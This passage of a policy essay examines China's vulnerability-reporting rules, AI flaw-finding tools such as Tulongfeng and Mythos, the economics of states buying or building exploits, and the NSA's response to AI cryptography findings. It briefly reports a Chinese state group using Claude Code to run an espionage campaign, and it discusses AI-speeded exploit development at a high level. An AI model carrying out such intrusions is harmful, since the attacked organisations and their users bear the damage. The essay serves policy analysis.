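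Chinese customers care less than American ones about being caught. According to DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees, elite "A-teams" use a zero-day first, and once someone discovers it, the government lets other groups have it, down to the "D-teams". The usual example is an attack on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021. One Chinese group was exploiting a flaw two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft on 5 January. Several others were using it before the patch came out on 2 March, and mass attacks began a day later.

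The spread before the patch strongly suggests some kind of sharing, although a leak or groups copying each other could also explain it. The rush afterwards is weaker evidence of sharing, since any competent attacker can learn from a patch where to look.

This tolerance for risk affects how useful AI is. An American agency may spend months testing an exploit that a model wrote in an afternoon, while a Chinese police department with a long list of targets might try it without that testing.

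### What the evidence supports

The iPhone case shows that at least one contest exploit reached government hackers, and the 2017 study gives good statistical evidence that the MSS used its database in the same way. The evidence on the RMSV is weaker. Cary and Del Rosso show that organisations connected to hacking can get the reports, and argue that these organisations "would be negligent" not to use them. That inference is reasonable, but they don't trace any report from MIIT to an attack.

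Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that Chinese groups were using more zero-days and called this a "likely" result of the RMSV. The rules had been in force for less than a year. Recorded Future's later counts of zero-days used by Chinese groups fell from 12 in 2023 to five in 2024, then rose to ten of the 104 identified worldwide in 2025 up to the time of writing.

Recorded Future thinks the decline may mean that China is saving its best exploits for a crisis, but acknowledges that outsiders may just be detecting fewer of them. Stockpiling is plausible, but if we take a rise in attacks as evidence that the RMSV is supplying hackers and a fall as evidence that it is adding to a stockpile, we can't learn much about the RMSV from the number of attacks.

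CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and power stations, each year from 2018 to 2020, but just ten in 2022. It is supposed to receive MIIT's reports and can publish a flaw once there is a patch. Cary and Del Rosso reason that if MIIT were passing other people's discoveries to the makers, the makers would release patches and CNCERT/CC would still publish the flaws, only later than before. They suspect that MIIT is not telling the makers. One foreign company said that it was reporting its own flaws to MIIT, getting nothing back, and hearing about far fewer flaws from China than it used to.

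This is worrying, but the data cover only one company and one year. Makers of industrial equipment may have been slow to patch, and Cary and Del Rosso themselves see signs of rivalry between the agencies that run the databases. Even if MIIT did withhold reports from makers, that would not show that anyone used the reports for hacking.

The system also has defensive uses. MIIT has a team that helps mobile developers fix flaws in their apps. If security companies can see every report, they can also start watching for attacks before a patch exists, which American companies often can't do. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access. They also doubt that early reports help defenders much, because makers in 2018 and 2019 took only about nine days to patch a flaw. A short wait limits attackers too, since a spy who gets a report on the second day has only about a week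 before the patch comes out. If AI makes the wait longer, an early report becomes more valuable.

### From robot contests to AI agents

China began trying to automate vulnerability discovery long before language models could do it well. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in Las Vegas in which machines attacked each other's software and patched their own. The winner, Mayhem, then finished last against 14 human teams, although it was ahead of some of them for the first ten hours. A Chinese policy adviser compared this to AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a world champion at the board game Go.

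DARPA never repeated the contest, but Cary (2021) counted at least seven Chinese versions between 2017 and 2021 in *Robot Hacking Games*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The MSS's 13th Bureau helped supervise the first three, and a military university won the first. One losing team reportedly just copied code that an American contestant had published. The military then took on more of the supervision, and in 2021 one of its laboratories ran a contest that paired people with machines. The prizes were only about $50,000, but Cary argues that universities and companies took part because the Communist Party wanted the technology.

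By 2021 developers had good tools for finding flaws, but people still did most of the work of writing exploits, and nobody trusted a machine to patch software on its own. Huawei had a machine-learning tool that found and fixed many flaws in the Linux kernel.

The new AI agents do much more of the work. On 24 June 2026, 360 (formerly Qihoo 360) announced Tulongfeng, which it presented as China's answer to Anthropic's Mythos. According to CBINEWS's *360发布AI漏洞挖掘工具，周鸿祎称超过Anthropic Mythos* (2026), a group of agents decides which parts of a program are most exposed, follows data through the code to find flaws, builds a test environment and writes exploits to check that the flaws are real. Zhou said that Chinese models were still 20% to 30% behind in basic ability, and that 360 made up for this by organising many agents into a team.

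By then Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws, of which Chinese regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3%. CBINEWS describes all 105 as high-risk, but *让Agent挖漏洞* (李, 2026), an article on the technology site DoNews, describes only some of them that way. The other 97% may be false alarms, minor flaws or reports waiting for review. The best evidence for the tool is three flaws that Microsoft acknowledged: a five-year-old one in the Windows kernel, an eight-year-old one in Office and a ten-year-old one in Excel. Microsoft doesn't publish the source code of these products, so Tulongfeng can apparently find flaws in closed software too.

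360 is offering the tool first to Chinese infrastructure operators and makers of domestic chips and software, much as Anthropic did with selected companies in its Glasswing project. According to the DoNews article, 360 has also reported 250,000 flaws to regulators during its twenty years in the business. That averages 12,500 a year, more than six times the combined minimum for all 151 CNNVD companies. The figure probably includes many small problems in individual websites, but it suggests that the CNNVD minimum is a poor guide to how much the state receives.

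GLM-5.3, a model from another Chinese AI company, Zhipu, found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, or about nine per project. Zhipu presumably doesn't make most of that software, so on the narrow reading of the RMSV, the ministry encourages it to report the flaws but doesn't require it to. After what happened to Alibaba, it would be surprising if a large AI company refused.

The duties in the 2021 rules apply whether a person or a model found the flaw. Newer Chinese AI policy has concentrated on other problems. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, covers agents that have too many permissions, follow malicious instructions or leak passwords, according to Зеркало.az's *Китай разворачивает новую систему кибербезопасности на базе ИИ* (2026).

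### The patch queue

The two-day reporting deadline made little difference when a company found a few flaws a month and fixed them quickly, but a company that uses a model to find hundreds at once has to report them all long before it can patch them.

Suppose a company scans its product with an AI model, finds 500 flaws and reports them all immediately. It patches 50 a week and releases the patches at the end of each week. The first 50 flaws stay unpatched for one week after the report and the last 50 for ten, so the state knows about each flaw for an average of 5.5 weeks before its patch comes out, more than four times the nine days that Cary and Del Rosso cite. If the company doubled its patching speed, the average would fall to three weeks.

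The state would have many flaws to choose from during those weeks. Each report gives the flaw's location and may include code that triggers it, so an AI model would only have to turn it into a reliable exploit. MIIT may also be able to handle the volume. In 2019 a research institute under the ministry hired a company to build a system that checks and scores reported flaws automatically. Unlike the American board that runs the VEP, MIIT does not have to hold a vote before the intelligence service can see a flaw.

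The company could reduce its exposure by fixing the most dangerous flaws first, or by using AI to write patches faster. It could also scan only as much code each week as it can patch, so that the state never knows about more than 50 unpatched flaws at a time. But the flaws it hasn't yet found would still be in the product, where anyone else with a good model could find them. An American company that sells nothing in China can scan everything at once and keep the list private.

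American AI companies may end up adding to the flaws China collects. When OpenAI or Anthropic reports a flaw to a software maker that also sells the product in China, the two-day deadline for telling MIIT would seem to apply, because the maker now knows of a flaw in its own product. If the maker complies, China learns about the flaw without having to find it.

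## Whether states will find flaws with their own AI or keep buying

If a model can find a usable flaw for about a thousand dollars, an intelligence agency may have less reason to pay a million for an exploit. Most public writing on AI vulnerability discovery is about software makers and criminals, so the argument that states will find flaws themselves is largely an inference from what companies have done. People who know the exploit trade have argued that states will keep buying, but they did so before the 2026 models came out.

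### Why an agency might stop buying

An agency that finds flaws itself avoids both the researcher's fee and the middlemen's mark-ups, and the mark-ups can be most of the price. But it has to do the testing and engineering that some of the mark-up pays for, and it has to pay for searches that find nothing.

A state that finds flaws with its own AI would also need to trust fewer outsiders. DeSombre Bernsen writes that the United States and China both buy from the same murky international market, so an American agency that finds a flaw itself at least avoids the risk that its broker has also sold the flaw to Beijing.

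An agency that uses its own AI to find a flaw doesn't know whether anyone else has found it, which is probably the biggest weakness in the argument for searching rather than buying. The software's maker is likely to find the same flaw if it runs the same model. To find flaws that stay secret, an agency needs something others lack, such as a better model, a much larger computing budget or a target that few other people are looking at. It also needs a copy of the model on its own machines, because a company running the model could see what the agency is searching for.

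An agency with its own AI could also start searching for flaws in an urgent target the same day, instead of asking contractors what they have in stock. But a cautious agency would still have to test the result before using it.

### What sellers still offer

Agencies often want a full exploit chain. A firm that has worked on iPhones for years probably has spare exploits, knows which ones work together, and can replace one when Apple fixes the flaw it uses. DeSombre Bernsen cites Google's finding that about half of the zero-days it caught attackers using in 2023 and 2024 came from commercial vendors that sell to governments. This suggests that governments rely heavily on the market, although Google could count only detected exploits, and careless customers are easier to detect.

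Agencies also turned to the market because they wanted more exploits but were producing fewer themselves. AI could let a small government team do much more, but the team would still need people who can direct the models and judge the results. Private firms want to hire the same people.

Exploit vendors can also use AI to find flaws. A vendor with ten government customers can spread the cost of a search across all of them, while an agency working alone pays the full cost. But the vendor does this by selling the same exploit several times, which makes it more likely that one of the customers will expose it.

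American policy is also moving towards more contracting. Risky Bulletin's *White House lets private companies carry out offensive cyber ops* describes an August 2026 executive order that lets private firms carry out hacking operations under strict government authority. An agency that hires a firm to run the whole operation may not care whether the firm found, bought or generated the exploit.

### Does the work still depend on headcount?

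In 2025 DeSombre Bernsen described finding flaws and writing exploits as manual work, so a country's output depended on how many skilled people it had. On that view, the United States had a serious problem because China had far more of them.

AI agents can now find flaws in public code with little human help. In OpenAI's Linux run, people only reviewed what the agents produced. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that getting a model to find bugs no longer takes much effort, though many of the crashes it produces are harmless.

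The evidence is less clear for well-defended products. *AI-Powered Exploit Breaks Apple M5 Security* (2026) reports that researchers working with Anthropic's Mythos Preview took five days to build a working exploit for the core of the operating system on Apple's M5 chip. They got past a hardware defence that Apple had spent five years developing. DeSombre Bernsen's interviewees estimated six to eighteen months, but that was for the whole job rather than a single exploit.

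The M5 team also needed human experts. If AI replaces experts, a country with few of them can catch up by buying computers, but if AI makes each expert ten times as productive, the country with more experts stays ahead, at least until it runs short of computing power or flaws to find. The Linux result looks more like replacement, and the Apple result looks more like AI making experts more productive. Governments pay most for exploits against products like Apple's, so I think the number of experts a country has may still matter.

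### A make-or-buy example

Whether a state should buy exploits or find flaws with its own AI depends on how long exploits last. Suppose a hypothetical agency pays $1 million for an exploit with a half-life of 12 months, meaning a 50% chance of losing it within a year. If the risk is the same every month, the exploit lasts 17.3 months on average (the half-life divided by 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2), so the agency pays about $58,000 per expected month of use.

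If AI discovery cuts an exploit's half-life to three months, its average life falls to 4.3 months and the cost rises to about $231,000 a month. A replacement would have to cost $250,000 to bring the monthly cost back to its old level.

Suppose the agency could instead run its own team for $5 million a year, including models and computers, and spend another $100,000 testing and finishing each exploit. The team would save $900,000 on every exploit the agency would otherwise have bought for $1 million, so it would pay for itself at between five and six exploits a year. The table converts this break-even point into the number of products the agency wants continuous access to, assuming it needs one exploit per product and replaces each one it loses.

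| Half-life | Purchase price | Cost per expected month | Products needed for the team to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | $1 million | $58,000 | 8 |
| 3 months | $1 million | $231,000 | 2 |
| 3 months | $250,000 | $58,000 | 12 |

Shorter exploit lifetimes favour in-house discovery if prices stay the same, because the agency has to replace its exploits more often. But if sellers use AI to cut their costs and competition brings the price down to $250,000, only an agency with many targets should have its own team. If finishing each exploit cost $300,000 instead of $100,000, a team could never compete with that price.

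The example assumes that bought and homemade exploits last equally long. A homemade exploit might last longer because nobody is reselling it, or it might not last as long because others using the same AI model could find the same flaw.

### Could governments run out of flaws?

In August 2026, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, argued that finding flaws with AI and buying them might both become much worse options for states (*Everything is about to "go dark"*, 2026). Governments took up hacking partly because encryption stopped them from reading messages in other ways, but hacking only works while there are flaws to exploit. Green thinks major software could run out of remotely exploitable flaws within about two years if makers use AI to find and patch them continuously. Ofonagoro writes that agencies that buy hacking tools could end up competing with the AI systems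 that makers use to remove the flaws (*AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*, 2026).

Green worries that governments might next demand backdoors, which are ways into a product that its maker builds in deliberately. Foreign spies could use those backdoors too. A TechCrunch article, which Chronicle reposted as *How AI could make it harder for governments to use hacking tools*, also reports that some people expect such demands to return.

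The security researcher Hamid Kashfi thinks far more flaws remain than this suggests, and estimates that about 20 go unreported for each one reported. If so, fixing every reported flaw would deal with less than 5% of the total. Nobody can check the estimate because it counts unreported flaws, and it doesn't show how many of them a spy could use.

An essay in Lawfare discusses whether flaws are sparse or dense. Fixing one flaw makes a product noticeably safer if it has six, but makes no real difference if it has 6,000. The evidence so far suggests that flaws are dense. In April 2026 alone, Mythos found 90 critical flaws and 141 important ones in SharePoint, Microsoft's collaboration software, according to a ProPublica investigation by Renee Dudley and Doris Burke that Techdirt republished. OpenAI's Linux runs also suggest this, with nearly six times as many usable flaws in October as in July.

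These flaws could still be a large backlog that software makers will eventually clear. The best argument for this, from *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, is that a defender who patches a flaw denies it to attackers forever, while an attacker has to keep finding new ones. Makers of closed software have a further advantage because they can give an AI model their source code and a foreign agency usually can't.

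Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, is more doubtful. In *Approaching zero bugs?* (2026), he points out that even the new tools miss problems and sometimes suggest faulty fixes, and that later tools will find bugs the current ones have missed. An agency with a newer model could therefore still find flaws in code that the software's maker has already checked, and makers keep adding new code.

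Complete exploit chains may become rarer even if individual flaws remain plentiful. Suppose an agency has an 80% chance of finding a working exploit for each of the three steps in a browser attack. If we make the simplifying assumption that the steps are independent, its chance of having all three is 51%. If patching halves the chance at each step to 40%, the chance of a full chain drops to about 6%. So Kashfi could be right about the number of flaws, and Green could still be right about access to phones and browsers.

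The near term probably favors attackers. For *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*, Otto (2026) interviewed three security veterans, including Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of Cyber Command. They warned that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them and that exploit development was speeding up. Their warning covers much the same two years as Green's forecast, and both could come true if attackers do well until makers catch up.

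Many owners will never catch up on patching their systems. Rob Joyce, the former White House cybersecurity coordinator, argues in TechCentral.ie's *Former US cyber official says AI-powered vulnerability detection will make things worse* (2025) that finding flaws is only part of the problem and that poorly maintained software will become the biggest risk. A government will probably still be able to get into an old router at a regional telephone company for years, but it will have more trouble getting into the new iPhone of a minister who installs every update.

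### What governments are already doing

The Pentagon was working on automation before the current models arrived. DARPA's INGOTS (Intelligent Generation of Tools for Security) programme aims to find and fix severe flaws that attackers could chain together in products such as browsers and phone operating systems. Its purpose is defensive, but a tool that can work out which flaws combine into a chain would also interest attackers. DeSombre Bernsen's husband managed the programme, which is relevant to the study's recommendation for more research on generating exploit chains automatically.

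The government-sponsored broker that the study proposes would improve how governments buy exploits, and AI could make it more useful than it looked in 2025. A central buyer that sees many offers could notice when two sellers have the same flaw, and it could buy single exploits to complete chains that government teams had mostly built. It would also keep some small firms in business. These firms already live with "feast-or-famine" contracts and might otherwise close before an agency's own search fails and it needs to buy from them. But a broker that takes a year to set up its purchasing rules could end up buying exploits that a model can produce in an afternoon.

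The NSA has access to the strongest American models, at least for testing. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slows them down. VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test top models by attacking them. Staff who run these tests will learn which models are good at finding flaws, but VandeHei doesn't say whether the NSA's hackers then use those models to find flaws.

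There is better public evidence that Chinese state hackers have used an American frontier model. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty organisations, with the model doing most of the work. The attackers relied mainly on common hacking tools, so the case shows a model running an espionage campaign, not finding a stock of zero-days. DeSombre Bernsen also found that China's offensive hacking industry already had close ties to its AI institutions by 2025.

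### Access to models, and power over their owners

American agencies are closer to the best models, but the companies that own those models are also using them to find and fix flaws in the software the agencies want to attack. A company may refuse to help the agencies search for flaws to exploit, or its model's safeguards may interfere. The US government has considerable informal power over these companies, and VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

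China's agencies have somewhat weaker models than American agencies but more legal power over companies. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations to support intelligence work, and 360, which built the Tulongfeng discovery tool, already works for the military. Many of the best Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so an agency can search for flaws on its own machines without telling the developer.

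People disagree about how much the gap in model quality matters. *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That* argues that small open models, especially when used in groups, are just as good as the leading companies' models. That claim is probably too strong for hard targets, where the newest models have done things earlier ones could not. But an agency that needs only one good flaw can run a weaker model many times and target products the American companies haven't checked.

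### The cryptography findings

In 2026, researchers at the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased AI models when they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries were of great interest to spies, but no government had bought them. In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

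The NSA then asked the companies to pause this research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays the New York Times's account that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with the NSA. The request became public in early December, weeks after it was made. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies paused. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October and that Google had nearly stopped in November. The joint statement mentions restricted access and tighter security but no pause.

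VandeHei reports that officials feared China could steal the work. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, says that telling AI labs to stop such research is unwise and won't work. The two companies also say that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause leaves less for China to steal, but it doesn't stop Chinese researchers from finding the same things themselves, and it may delay the warning to everyone who needs to change their encryption.

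Unlike the flaws that brokers sell, these cryptographic weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so no single maker can patch them and users have to move to new standards. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, do not expect to finish moving their own systems until the first half of 2027. A secret that stays useful for that long is worth far more to a spy agency than another Linux flaw, so the NSA may never take this much interest in the ordinary flaws that AI finds.

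According to Reuters' sources, the rules the NSA is considering would require security clearances for sensitive code-breaking work, limit what commercial users can do and give the agency a first look at significant findings. If the NSA extended these rules to software, it would get an early look at the flaws AI companies discover and have less need to buy flaws or search for them itself. China already gets an early look at software flaws through its two-day reporting rule.
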